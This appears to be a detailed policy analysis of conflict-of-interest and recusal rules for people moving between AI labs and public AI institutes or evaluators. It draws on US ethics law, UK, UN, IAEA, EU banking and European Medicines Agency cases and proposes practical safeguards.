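Suppose an engineer leaves a private lab for a public AI institute with $2 million of vested shares and $3 million of unvested shares. The engineer's work at the institute could raise the lab's share price by 10%. If the lab let the unvested shares keep vesting, a favourable decision would be worth $500,000 to the engineer. The table shows how much of that incentive remains under five arrangements. In all of them the unvested shares lapse, as they usually do when someone leaves.

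| Arrangement | What the engineer keeps | Gain from a 10% price rise | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate sale | $2 million, less tax and any discount | None | A future job at the lab |
| Frozen price | $2 million, paid later | None | The buyer's ability to pay |
| Blind trust | Shares worth $2 million | $200,000 until the trustee sells | Almost unchanged at first |
| Forfeiture of all shares | Nothing | None | Hope that the lab will restore them |
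| Recusal | Shares worth $2 million | $200,000, but no part in decisions about the lab | Decisions about rivals |

An immediate sale is the cleanest arrangement if the lab permits it and the engineer can find a buyer. A buyer who knows the engineer has to sell may demand a discount, and a discount of 20% would cost the engineer $400,000. A full-time American federal employee could at least defer the tax on the sale.

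If the shares can't be sold quickly, fixing their price works almost as well, provided that the money doesn't come from the lab. If the lab owes the $2 million, the engineer still depends on it staying solvent. A decision that raised its chance of failing from 5% to 15% would cost the engineer an expected $200,000, as much as a 10% fall in the price of the original shares. Using an independent buyer, or setting the money aside in a separate account on the first day, avoids that problem. Fixed prices have come up in the United States as well as Britain, as the White House expected one for some of the funds that Sacks was selling.

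In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the owner what happens to them. This works for a portfolio of listed shares, which the trustee can gradually replace until the owner no longer knows what the trust holds. It works less well for an engineer who puts in one private company's shares, because the engineer knows what the trust holds and that the trustee can't easily sell it. American rules therefore treat the original assets as a conflict until the trustee has disposed of them, and generally keep assets with transfer restrictions out of approved blind trusts.

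Forfeiting everything removes the financial incentive, but few people would accept the loss. The unvested shares alone are worth $3 million, more than 17 years' pay at $172,400, the salary used earlier to estimate the cost of garden leave. The lab could informally promise to restore the shares if the engineer returned, but that would bring the incentive back, because a 10% rise in the share price would add $300,000 to their value. The promise may also count as an arrangement for future employment, which section 208 treats as an interest in the lab. If the lab instead replaced the shares with a fixed cash payment, the amount would not vary with the share price, but the engineer would be taking money from a company they supervise.

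If an engineer at a public AI institute owns $2 million of shares in a lab, recusal lets the engineer keep them, but the institute loses some of the engineer's work. Recusal only from decisions about that lab would still leave conflicts of interest. If delaying a rival's model raised the lab's share price by 3%, the engineer would gain $60,000 by being strict with the rival. A rule for all labs that raised their value by 2% would earn the engineer $40,000. To avoid both conflicts, the engineer would also have to stand aside from decisions about other labs and from rules that apply to all of them, which make up most of the institute's work.

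## Recusal in practice: cases from AI policy and banking supervision

A former lab employee who has sold every share may still feel loyal to old colleagues or want their approval. Section 208, the American criminal law on financial conflicts, does not cover those feelings. Two ethics rules for executive branch employees, sections 2635.502 and 2635.503 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are meant to address them through recusal. Breaking either rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

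### The one-year rule for a former employer

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) lists the people and organisations with which an official has a "covered relationship". They include close relatives, the employers of a spouse, parent or child, and anyone the official worked for in the past year as an employee, director, consultant or contractor.

When a former employer is a party to a matter, the official has to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If so, the official stays out of the matter unless the agency gives permission. The agency can also raise the question itself. The official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant to the decision.

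The year runs from the day the official resigned from the old job. An engineer who leaves a lab in January and joins a public testing centre in July has to stay out of matters involving the lab for only six months. From the following January, the engineer may test the lab's newest model, even if their friends still work there.

The agency can let an official take part earlier if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the doubt it would raise. The agency may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the official would have, and how hard it would be to reassign the work. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a new SEC employee whose last employer, a brokerage, is under investigation for insider trading. The agency might have to keep the employee off the investigation but could let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

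In AI, the difficulty of reassigning the work is likely to outweigh the other factors. A small testing centre can often argue truthfully that nobody else on its staff can run a particular test, so the shortage of experts that makes recusal disruptive also makes exceptions easy to justify.

Outsiders may never learn whether an official stood aside or was allowed to take part. Most officials don't have to put a recusal in writing, and the agency has to document its permission only if the official asks for a record. A testing centre could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of who has stood aside from each company's tests and who has been allowed to take part.

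### The two-year rule after a special payment

Some employers give departing employees a parting payment because they are going into government. CustomsMobile's *Overview*, a copy of the rules as they stood in February 2026, includes a stricter rule for these payments. It applies if the employer pays more than $10,000, in cash or investments, and decided to do so after learning that the person was a candidate for a government post. The official must then stay out of matters to which that employer is a party for two years from the date of the payment, unless the agency grants a waiver. This requirement applies whether or not a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality.

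The two-year recusal runs from the date the official receives the money. An official paid a month before taking office has 23 months of recusal left on the first day. One paid a month after starting is recused until 25 months into the job, and the agency must also check whether the former employer was illegally topping up a government salary.

The rule exempts payments under a programme that treats people entering government no better than anyone else. Suppose a lab normally cancels unvested shares when staff leave but lets one engineer keep $3 million of them because the engineer is joining a testing centre. The rule would probably cover that payment. If the lab's written plan lets every departing engineer keep the same proportion, the two-year rule doesn't apply, although section 208 still applies for as long as the engineer holds the shares. An $11,000 farewell bonus can therefore lead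 to a longer recusal than a $3 million payout. The exemption makes some sense if the worry is that a firm will buy goodwill from one future official, but less if the worry is gratitude, which a generous plan for everyone can also produce.

### Rules that affect every lab

Both rules cover only a "particular matter involving specific parties". *How to Be Impartial in Performing Official Duties*, a guide on Military.com, gives contracts, permits and pending cases as examples and excludes general rulemaking. In an example from the regulations themselves, an official who took a covered payment from a coal mine operator may not help decide whether that operator has to restore a particular site, but may help draft a land-restoration law that applies to every coal mine.

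This distinction is sensible in an industry with many firms, because each one gets only a small part of the benefit from a lenient law. It is much harder to defend with five main developers. Suppose a regulator plans to require outside testing of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the five labs' next models will use 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 units. A threshold of 3 would cover four of them, and a threshold of 6 only two. An official from the lab at 5 units could argue for 6, which would exempt the old employer and delay the two rivals with larger models. Section 2635.502 doesn't require the official to recuse themselves, because no company is a party to the rule.

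An official from the largest lab might instead prefer a threshold of 3. Testing costs that are minor for a large company could seriously burden the lab at 4 units. Both officials could give respectable technical reasons for their preferred number and believe them.

Section 208 is stricter because it also covers rules aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. The table compares two officials in their first year after leaving a lab.

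| Task | Official with no remaining financial interest | Official with shares above the exempt limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the old employer's model | Barred unless the agency gives permission | Barred without a waiver |
| Testing a rival's model | Usually allowed | Barred if the result would directly affect the old employer's value |
| Setting a threshold for all five developers | Allowed | Barred without a waiver |
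| Advising on AI and the economy in general | Allowed | Usually allowed |

How an institute organises its work can also affect who needs to recuse. In another of the regulations' examples, an official is buying a restaurant from a property developer who has bid for a government lease. A reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality in judging that bid or a competitor's. By analogy, a former employee of one lab should probably stay out of an exercise that ranks all five labs' models. If the institute tests each model separately and someone else compiles the ranking, the former employee could test the other four labs' models.

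Extending recusal to every industry-wide rule would take former lab staff off the work a regulator most needs them for. A manager can still choose not to assign an official to such a rule, as the American regulations expressly allow. A regulator could also require recusal only when a general decision would help the old employer more than its rivals. The British government adopted a version of this approach in September 2026, under some pressure.

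### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford wrote the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and helped create the body that became the AI Security Institute. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. His appointment to lead Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America became public on 2 September 2026, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so he would have chaired a public body while working for one of its suppliers.

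The government had known about the plan since 31 July. The science minister told the Commons science committee by letter that officials had assessed both actual and perceived conflicts and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stand aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to profit from anything he learned at ARIA. Anthropic said that he was not privy to ARIA's commercial discussions with it, which the agency's executives handled with outside lawyers.

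MPs were not persuaded. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said in a statement, quoted in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out.

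McDonald's reply came on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, on stricter terms:

- Clifford had to stand aside from decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit", even indirectly.
- ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships during the period.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
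- If Anthropic took a public position that might clash with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

The first condition addresses the gap in the American rules. It would cover an official who chose a threshold of 6 to spare one lab, provided someone recognised which lab the threshold helped, but not a decision that favoured all five labs equally. By McDonald's account, the safeguards agreed in August had concentrated on benefits to Anthropic itself. The government had therefore set narrower terms for an arrangement with no announced end than for a two-month handover.

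The ban on partnerships restricted ARIA as well as its chair. If the agency's researchers had needed a new agreement with Anthropic that autumn, they would have had to wait or go to another lab. Recusal is supposed to let an organisation carry on without one person, but ARIA had to give up the option of new agreements with Anthropic to keep its chair for two more months.

McDonald expressed confidence in the new terms and asked officials to review the department's procedures. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is no longer enough. A reasonable answer is that recusal works while the conflicted matters are few and easy to separate from the rest of the job. Onwurah had pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is about AI or uses it. A chair also shapes the agenda and supervises the executives who take over the conflicted decisions, so recusal from individual items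 may not achieve much.

Clifford's earlier government post came with much more detailed public conditions. When he became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, he declared about 40 direct investments. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) shows that he agreed to make no new AI investments and to stay out of public purchasing decisions. He was to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed, an arrangement like Ian Hogarth's. He also had to stay out of investment decisions at his venture capital firm until ten weeks after the appointment ended.

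In 2026, by contrast, MPs asked for the terms after the job had been announced. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked for details of the arrangement and for the department to publish its assessment (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). McDonald's letter to Onwurah summarised the assessment but did not include it. Publishing the August terms when Anthropic announced the appointment would have let MPs examine the safeguards before deciding they were inadequate, though it would not have removed the conflict.

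Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, according to The Next Web. The arrangement collapsed before anyone could find out whether recusal would have protected ARIA's decisions. The case does show that a department can approve a recusal plan in private and find within days that Parliament won't accept it. For a regulator that relies on trust, such a rejection is a practical failure even if every safeguard would have worked.

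### Collin Burns and the American testing centre

Clifford lost a public role because he was joining Anthropic. Collin Burns had already left the company when he was removed from the US testing centre. Accounts disagree on why he was removed and on whether he had properly started the job.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department for an explanation in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He wrote that Burns was ousted four days into the job and that many people believed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was the cause. Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Her sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said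 the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The Daily Signal initially reported that Burns would leave the centre, then corrected the story. The department did not explain why it preferred someone else so soon after choosing Burns. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a "supply chain risk". This hostility establishes a motive, but Khanna's letter only relays what many people believe about the decision, without direct evidence of who made it or why.

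If the administration's concern was a conflict of interest, recusal was an ordinary remedy. Burns could have stood aside from Anthropic's tests for the rest of the year after his resignation and left those decisions to a deputy. That would have been awkward for the head of a centre with five main developers to test, but less disruptive than replacing him. Neither Mitchell nor Khanna mentions any such plan. The recusal rule also includes a note that nothing in it implies officials should stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. An administration may still prefer a director who shares its outlook, but that is a political choice, and recusal can't satisfy it.

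Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In the letter, Khanna first describes Fall's departure as a resignation but later asks why the White House ousted him.

The episode may discourage some good candidates from the labs, though one case isn't enough to estimate how many. We also can't infer whether Burns would have been lenient towards Anthropic or unusually hard on it, since he had no time to make decisions that could have shown either.

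### The leak from the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

The central facts of one banking case are not in dispute. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which assigned him to advise a bank he had once helped to supervise. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, passed him confidential supervisory documents, and Bansal shared confidential material with colleagues at Goldman.

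New York's Department of Financial Services imposed a $50 million penalty on Goldman in October 2015, and the Federal Reserve Board added $36.3 million in August 2016. Goldman's two penalties together came to about 1% of its 2014 profit. Bansal and Gross both pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation, with fines of $5,000 for Bansal and $2,000 for Gross.

Recusal would have done little to prevent this. It stops an official from taking part in a decision, but Gross didn't need to decide anything about the bank to send its documents to a friend. Preventing such leaks requires limiting who can open a file and recording who does. An AI evaluator recused from one lab's tests could leak the results in a similar way if they can still open the shared folder. So could an evaluator with no conflict of interest whose former teammate now works for a rival lab.

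One proven leak shows that a ban on certain tasks doesn't always keep confidential information safe, but it doesn't show how often such leaks happen. The public record includes only the leaks that someone detected, and it leaves out officials who recused themselves and caused no trouble. Known scandals can therefore help a regulator find gaps in its rules, but they can't be used to estimate what share of former staff will exploit those gaps.

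### Friends, outside-paid staff and shared funders

American ethics rules can cover friendships. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a Defense Department employee who tests a jet engine and whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Friends aren't on the list of covered relationships, but a catch-all clause lets the employee decide that others would reasonably doubt their impartiality. The clause is weak because it normally depends on the employee mentioning the friendship. An ethics office can look up where a recruit used to work much more easily than it can find out who their friends are.

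Some ties do not justify recusal. In another example, an official tests aircraft electronics made by a company that has just hired the official's adult child for its human resources department. The official has a covered relationship with the company but may reasonably continue, because the child's work is unrelated to the tests. An AI institute will need similar judgement, since a rule excluding anyone who knows someone at a lab would rule out most of the field.

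Money can also connect an official to a company through several organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one case. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while Georgetown University continued to pay his salary, under a law that lets universities and think tanks lend staff to the government. His centre at Georgetown received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

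Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that AI fellows in government could be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

The evidence for influence in this case is thin. The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month, so the foundation was not in effect paying for his time in the White House. Anthropic's support for the controls is also weak evidence of a favour, because many people with no stake in the company supported them on national security grounds. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had complied with all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

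Still, the case shows that the recusal rule covers little of such a chain. Buchanan had a covered relationship with his university because it was his employer, but not with its donor or a company in which the donor had invested. Chip restrictions for a whole industry are also unlikely to count as a matter involving specific parties. Extending recusal to every donor's investments would be unworkable, because a large university has thousands of donors. A narrower disclosure rule would be more practical. It would require anyone on loan to an AI regulator to name any funder that pays for a large share of their home institution's AI work and to say whether that funder owns part of a lab.

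In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. As with the shares that lab employees pledge, the charity can still profit from the stake, though Moskovitz no longer can.

### METR and private evaluators

The same questions now arise about evaluators outside government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs with "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He named METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, as a suitable evaluator. In a post quoted by Townhall, David Sacks, who had kept AI investments under a White House waiver while an adviser there, told the labs to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

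METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the conflict that credit-rating agencies have, since METR doesn't lose a fee if its report is harsh. The policy doesn't address Sacks's complaint about friendships and shared donors. An evaluator can refuse a lab's money and still depend on the lab for access, or on a donor who also owns part of the lab.

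In the passage quoted, Sacks gave no example of a finding that METR had softened for Anthropic. The repeat testing suggested earlier for public institutes would also help check his accusation, provided that the second group had different funders. If that group kept finding serious faults that METR had missed in Anthropic's models, but not in other labs' models, the accusation would have some support.

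Evaluators placed inside a lab get better information, but their social ties to its staff become a bigger problem. Working beside the engineers every day, they can ask about a strange result at once and see tests that never reach a final report. They will also make friends there and may come to see the engineers' deadlines as their own. Rotating evaluators between labs would limit this, but they would take each lab's secrets to the next.

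The American recusal rules described here apply to executive branch employees, so they do not cover the staff of a private evaluator. The evaluator's independence would have to come from the law that creates its role, or from contracts. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, describes one possible law. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly, and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours.

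Registration identifies evaluators but does not make them independent. The law would also need to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, and whether its staff may own shares in a lab or move straight to one they have reviewed. Limits on shareholdings will achieve little if the developer can dismiss an evaluator after a critical report.

The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts. If an overridden law set conditions on auditors' independence, those conditions could be lost. Congress would then have to write its own into the federal law or leave developers and their evaluators to agree on them by contract.

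## Conflict-of-interest rules in existing international bodies

Staff of international bodies, like private evaluators, fall outside the American recusal rules and section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts. An American who held shares in a lab while testing its models for a United Nations (UN) agency would break neither. The UN Convention against Corruption requires member countries to make it a crime to bribe international officials, but keeping shares bought years earlier isn't bribery.

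Under a 1946 convention, UN officials also have immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. This stops a government from prosecuting an inspector whose findings it dislikes, but it also normally stops a company from suing a biased official who has harmed it. The Secretary-General has a duty to waive the immunity if it would obstruct justice and the waiver would not harm the UN, so the UN itself decides whether a national court can hear the case. The UN also writes the conflict-of-interest rules, investigates breaches and imposes the penalties, and it may prefer to keep an embarrassing case quiet.

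### What the UN asks of serving staff

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to seek or take instructions from any government or other outside authority. Under Staff Regulation 1.2(m), a conflict of interest exists when a staff member's personal interests interfere with their duties or with the independence and impartiality the post requires. The staff member must disclose the conflict to the head of office, and the organisation must resolve it in favour of the organisation's interests. Staff also need the Secretary-General's approval for any outside job, paid or unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Outside activities* (2006).

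The fullest account of how these rules work is Sukayri's *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest* (2017), written for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight body. Sukayri found that the rules covered personal conflicts well in theory, but they do less about appearances. The 2002 standards of conduct for international officials counted it as a conflict if an official only appeared to benefit improperly. The current definition leaves appearances out, though another passage still warns staff against helping outsiders in ways that might look like preferential treatment.

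Since 2006 the UN has also run a financial disclosure programme. Staff at director level and above must declare their assets, debts, outside activities and affiliations every year, as must staff who buy goods, manage investments or have direct access to confidential information about purchases or investments. The ethics office can then advise them to sell a holding or stand aside from a task. Because the requirement depends on rank and involvement in purchasing or investment, a mid-level scientist who judged companies' products but bought nothing for the UN would not normally have to file.

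An outside firm reviewed almost 5,500 of these statements each year and verified 5% of them, or about 275. If it chose them at random, someone who filed for four years would have about a 19% chance of being checked at least once. Ethics officers told Sukayri that such programmes rely on filers' honesty. They are meant to help honest people notice a conflict, and several officials said they were not designed to catch liars.

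It is hard to tell how many conflicts the programmes find. The UN refugee agency reported problems with fewer than 1% of its participants. At UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, 22% of questionnaires in 2016 (84 of 384) indicated a possible conflict. The gap probably reflects what each body asks and counts more than how its staff behave. The refugee agency paid more than $500,000 to have 1,500 statements reviewed, or roughly $333 each. At that price, reviewing the statements of 50 AI evaluators would cost about $17,000 a year, far less than the cost of garden leave.

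New staff at the UN Development Programme complete a conflict-of-interest form on appointment. The hiring manager sees the form, so that nobody accidentally assigns recruits to work that conflicts with their interests. Sukayri considered this an excellent practice and recommended a similar form for everyone who joins a UN body, including people on short contracts. Since 2016, the UN Ethics Office has also reviewed the interests of candidates for the most senior posts before their appointment.

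International bodies do discipline serving staff over conflicts of interest. The World Food Programme reported that conflicts of interest accounted for 20% of the misconduct cases that led to sanctions in 2016. The UN Industrial Development Organization dismissed a staff member who had failed to disclose a close relationship in a purchasing case.

### What the UN can do after someone leaves

It is much harder to discipline staff after they leave. The United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), a bulletin from Secretary-General Kofi Annan, bars former staff for one year from taking a job or money from a supplier they dealt with personally in their last three years of service. For two years, they may not contact the UN on anyone's behalf about purchasing matters that were their responsibility in those three years. Serving staff who receive a job offer from such a supplier must report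 it and stop dealing with the company.

The bulletin applies only to people who took part in purchasing. This includes many tasks, from drafting specifications to auditing the process, but not testing a product for safety or investigating a company. The one-year ban also covers only suppliers the person dealt with, though Sukayri describes it as covering any UN supplier. A vaccine buyer could leave at once for a company that sells trucks to the UN, if they had never dealt with that company.

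A former staff member who breaks the rules gets a note in their personnel file recommending that the UN not employ them again, which is little deterrent to someone who has just taken a better-paid job. The supplier faces a stronger penalty because it can lose its registration, and so its chance to sell to the UN. Sukayri reports a few cases in which country offices of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, disqualified companies that had hired its former staff too soon. This penalty works because the company wants to sell to the organisation, so it would not affect a lab that sold nothing to an AI body.

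Sukayri concluded that no UN organisation had the legal power to enforce its post-employment restrictions or the means to monitor people who had left. The main obstacle is that staff rules don't bind former staff, rather than immunity, since taking a private job is not an official act. He recommended that UN bodies write the restrictions into employment contracts by December 2019, which would give them a basis for legal action against former employees. The Secretary-General sent the General Assembly a formal response to the review in August 2018, together with comments from the heads of the UN's agencies (United Nations, *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest*, 2018).

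### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asks staff for an annual declaration of interests. Its human resources division and ethics adviser review the declarations, but nobody outside the agency verifies them. The agency does not use the detailed financial statements that the UN requires of senior staff.

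IAEA careers generally have a seven-year limit, so most staff know from the start that they will have to find another job. Sukayri found that the limit affects the agency's ethics advice. When staff ask to attend a conference run by a private company, the adviser considers the agency's interests but also the staff's need to stay in touch with their field and remain employable. This is a sensible way to treat people on fixed terms, but it also means that the agency helps its staff stay close to possible employers while they still work for it.

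The IAEA's purchasing rules cover both directions of the revolving door. The agency will not hire someone as a consultant to evaluate a supplier until a year after they leave that supplier. Suppliers in the same technical field may not hire former IAEA staff for two years after they leave, and former staff who start their own company must wait as long before bidding for the agency's contracts. These rules are stricter than those in the UN bulletin because they cover a whole technical field, but they have the same weakness in enforcement.

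The treaties support confidentiality more firmly. The IAEA's founding statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by requiring staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants as well as weapons sites, to sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The director-general must discipline staff who break these agreements and may waive their immunity for a serious breach. But the convention says the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose trade secret leaked could not recover its losses from the organisation.

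Both bodies mainly oversee governments, so they are an imperfect model for a body that would oversee companies. An inspector's most obvious conflict of interest is loyalty to their own country. The country under inspection can object to individual inspectors before they arrive. This helps it avoid inspectors it considers hostile, but doesn't screen out those who are too friendly to it, since no country would object to them.

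### The banking regulator who joined a lobby group

EU bodies face more outside scrutiny than UN bodies do. Ádám Farkas ran the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write the rules for Europe's banks and tests whether they could survive a crisis. On 1 August 2019 he told its chairperson that he was leaving to become chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks. The EBA could have forbidden the move under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, but approved it with conditions.

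The conditions were stricter than in most such cases. Farkas spent his last three months at the EBA on paid leave. After he joined AFME, he could not lobby EBA staff or contact them professionally for two years. For 18 months, he could not help AFME or its members on subjects he had worked on in his last three years at the EBA. He could never use confidential information from the job.

A coalition of civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. In May 2020 she found that the EBA should have forbidden the move, and said that if this move did not justify a ban, no move would. She reasoned that the EBA had no way to check whether Farkas was obeying the conditions or advising his new colleagues on how to lobby his old office. Even if he tried his best to comply, he could not forget what he knew or keep it from influencing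 his decisions at AFME.

The EBA had a serious argument against a ban, because EU law protects the right to work and lets an institution forbid a job only if milder restrictions are not enough. The coalition replied that a ban would have kept Farkas out of one job and left him free to take others. That reply is persuasive when the head of a regulator wants to lead the industry's lobby, but it would be weaker for a junior specialist with few possible employers.

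The European Ombudsman also criticised the delay in cutting off his access to confidential information. He kept it until 23 September, 53 days after he gave notice, although he was on leave for three of those weeks and had withdrawn from regulatory work on 26 August. His conduct before he gave notice is more troubling, because he did not stand aside from any of his duties after a recruiter working for AFME first approached him on 18 April, or while he was being interviewed from May to July. During that time he worked on the impact of new international capital rules for banks, spoke with AFME at one of its events and agreed to circulate its position papers inside the EBA. The EBA maintained that none of this created a conflict of interest, and the inquiry did not find that he had favoured AFME.

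The Ombudsman could not undo the appointment because Farkas had already started the job, but the EBA accepted all three of her recommendations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*, the EBA now normally suspends access to confidential information once it learns that someone is leaving for a job in the financial sector or one that serves it. It has published criteria for forbidding a move, based on the seniority of both jobs, the person's confidential knowledge and the new employer's influence, and it summarises the restrictions in its job advertisements. The EBA also stopped Farkas from becoming a non-executive director of a British financial lobby group.

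Under the new policy, staff should tell their manager when they are negotiating for a job that could appear to affect their independence. If Farkas had followed this rule, his manager would have known about his talks months earlier. The policy still depends on employees disclosing talks about a job they may not get.

The European Parliament was stricter about hiring from industry than the EBA had been about departures to it. The Parliament Magazine's *EBA risked perpetuating one of the core regulatory problems* reports that Parliament rejected Gerry Cross as Farkas's successor because he had once worked for AFME. The EBA had already allowed Farkas to leave for the same lobby group, which gained a leader who knew the regulator. Rejecting Cross meant that the EBA also lost a candidate who knew the industry.

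### How the medicines agency grades its experts

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on whether to allow a drug onto the market. It relies on outside experts, many of whom have worked with drug companies. *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) divides experts' interests into direct ones, such as a job, consultancy or shares, and indirect ones, such as running a company's clinical trial. What an expert may do depends on the interest, how recent it is and the expert's role at EMA. The table shows the main rules that have applied to ordinary committee members since May 2025.

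| Interest | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Job at a drug company | No role at all | No work on that company's drugs |
| Shares in a drug company | No role at all | No restriction |
| Running a company's drug trial | No work on that drug or others for the same condition | No work on that drug |
| Close relative with a direct interest | No work on that company's drugs | No restriction |
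| Company grant to the expert's institution | No restriction | No restriction |

Committee chairs face stricter limits and must not have worked for a drug company in the previous three years. The agency publishes experts' declarations and CVs, along with minutes showing which experts recused themselves from which matters.

The rules on shares are simple and strict. Unlike the American rules, they don't exempt small holdings, although experts may keep diversified funds that someone else manages. They don't require a cooling-off period, so an expert could join a committee the day after selling shares. The family rule is harder to defend. An expert who owns €10,000 of shares in a drug company can't take part in any of the agency's work, but one whose spouse owns the same shares is excluded only from work on that company's drugs, even though the money may belong to the same household.

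Under a similar system for AI, an engineer who had left a lab 18 months earlier and sold their shares could evaluate rival labs' models immediately, but would have to wait another 18 months to evaluate their old lab's. The American rule on former employers would no longer apply. The rule for current trials would be much more restrictive in AI than in medicine, because it bars an expert from evaluating any drug for the same condition, and most frontier models serve the same purposes. Someone running a study for one lab would probably be unable to evaluate any other lab's models.

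### When one expert's conflict overturns a decision

The EMA's current policy is partly a response to a lawsuit. In 2018 the French company D & A Pharma asked for permission to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The EMA's main committee advised against approval. When the company asked for a second look, the committee consulted outside experts and advised against approval again. The European Commission refused permission in July 2020. D & A Pharma sued, arguing that two of the experts had conflicts of interest. One of them was leading a trial of another company's drug for alcohol dependence.

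The EU's General Court rejected the case, partly because the experts had reached their opinion collectively, neither of the two had led the group, and the company had no evidence that either had said anything biased. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this reasoning in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). It held that an EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever the expert actually did. Any member of a small group may influence the others, and because the discussions were confidential, no company could have produced the evidence the lower court wanted.

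The judges accepted that the EMA needs good experts and has wide discretion in balancing expertise against independence. But they said it could not widen its pool of experts by loosening its rules so far that the procedure stopped being impartial, for example by letting someone with a current interest in a rival drug join the group without any restriction.

The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal almost six years after the company applied. It found that a member of the group had a conflict of interest, and that the EMA was wrong to convene a special group when it already had a standing one for psychiatry. The ruling did not establish that Hopveus worked, and the judges declined to consider new evidence on that question.

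The judgment immediately affected another drug. A group of EMA experts had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling, to discuss lecanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. After the ruling, the agency annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, which delayed the drug's approval, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

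The American research on advisory committees focused on whether financial ties changed votes. In the EU, one expert's conflict of interest can invalidate a decision even if every other expert would have reached the same conclusion. An agency therefore has a strong reason to check experts' interests before a meeting, when replacing one is easy.

Court enforcement also protects companies from experts biased against them better than it protects the public from experts biased in the companies' favor. A company that loses has every reason to search the experts' careers for a tie to a competitor and use it to challenge the decision, but a company that wins will not complain that an expert was too friendly. A rival might sue if the courts allow it, but patients and the public rarely have the money or the legal standing to do so.

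The EMA tightened its rules after this case and an earlier one about a cancer drug. According to EMA's *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025), the rulings meant that an expert with a conflict had to stay out of the discussion as well as the vote. Under the old policy, the leader of a drug's trial could still join the discussion of that drug.

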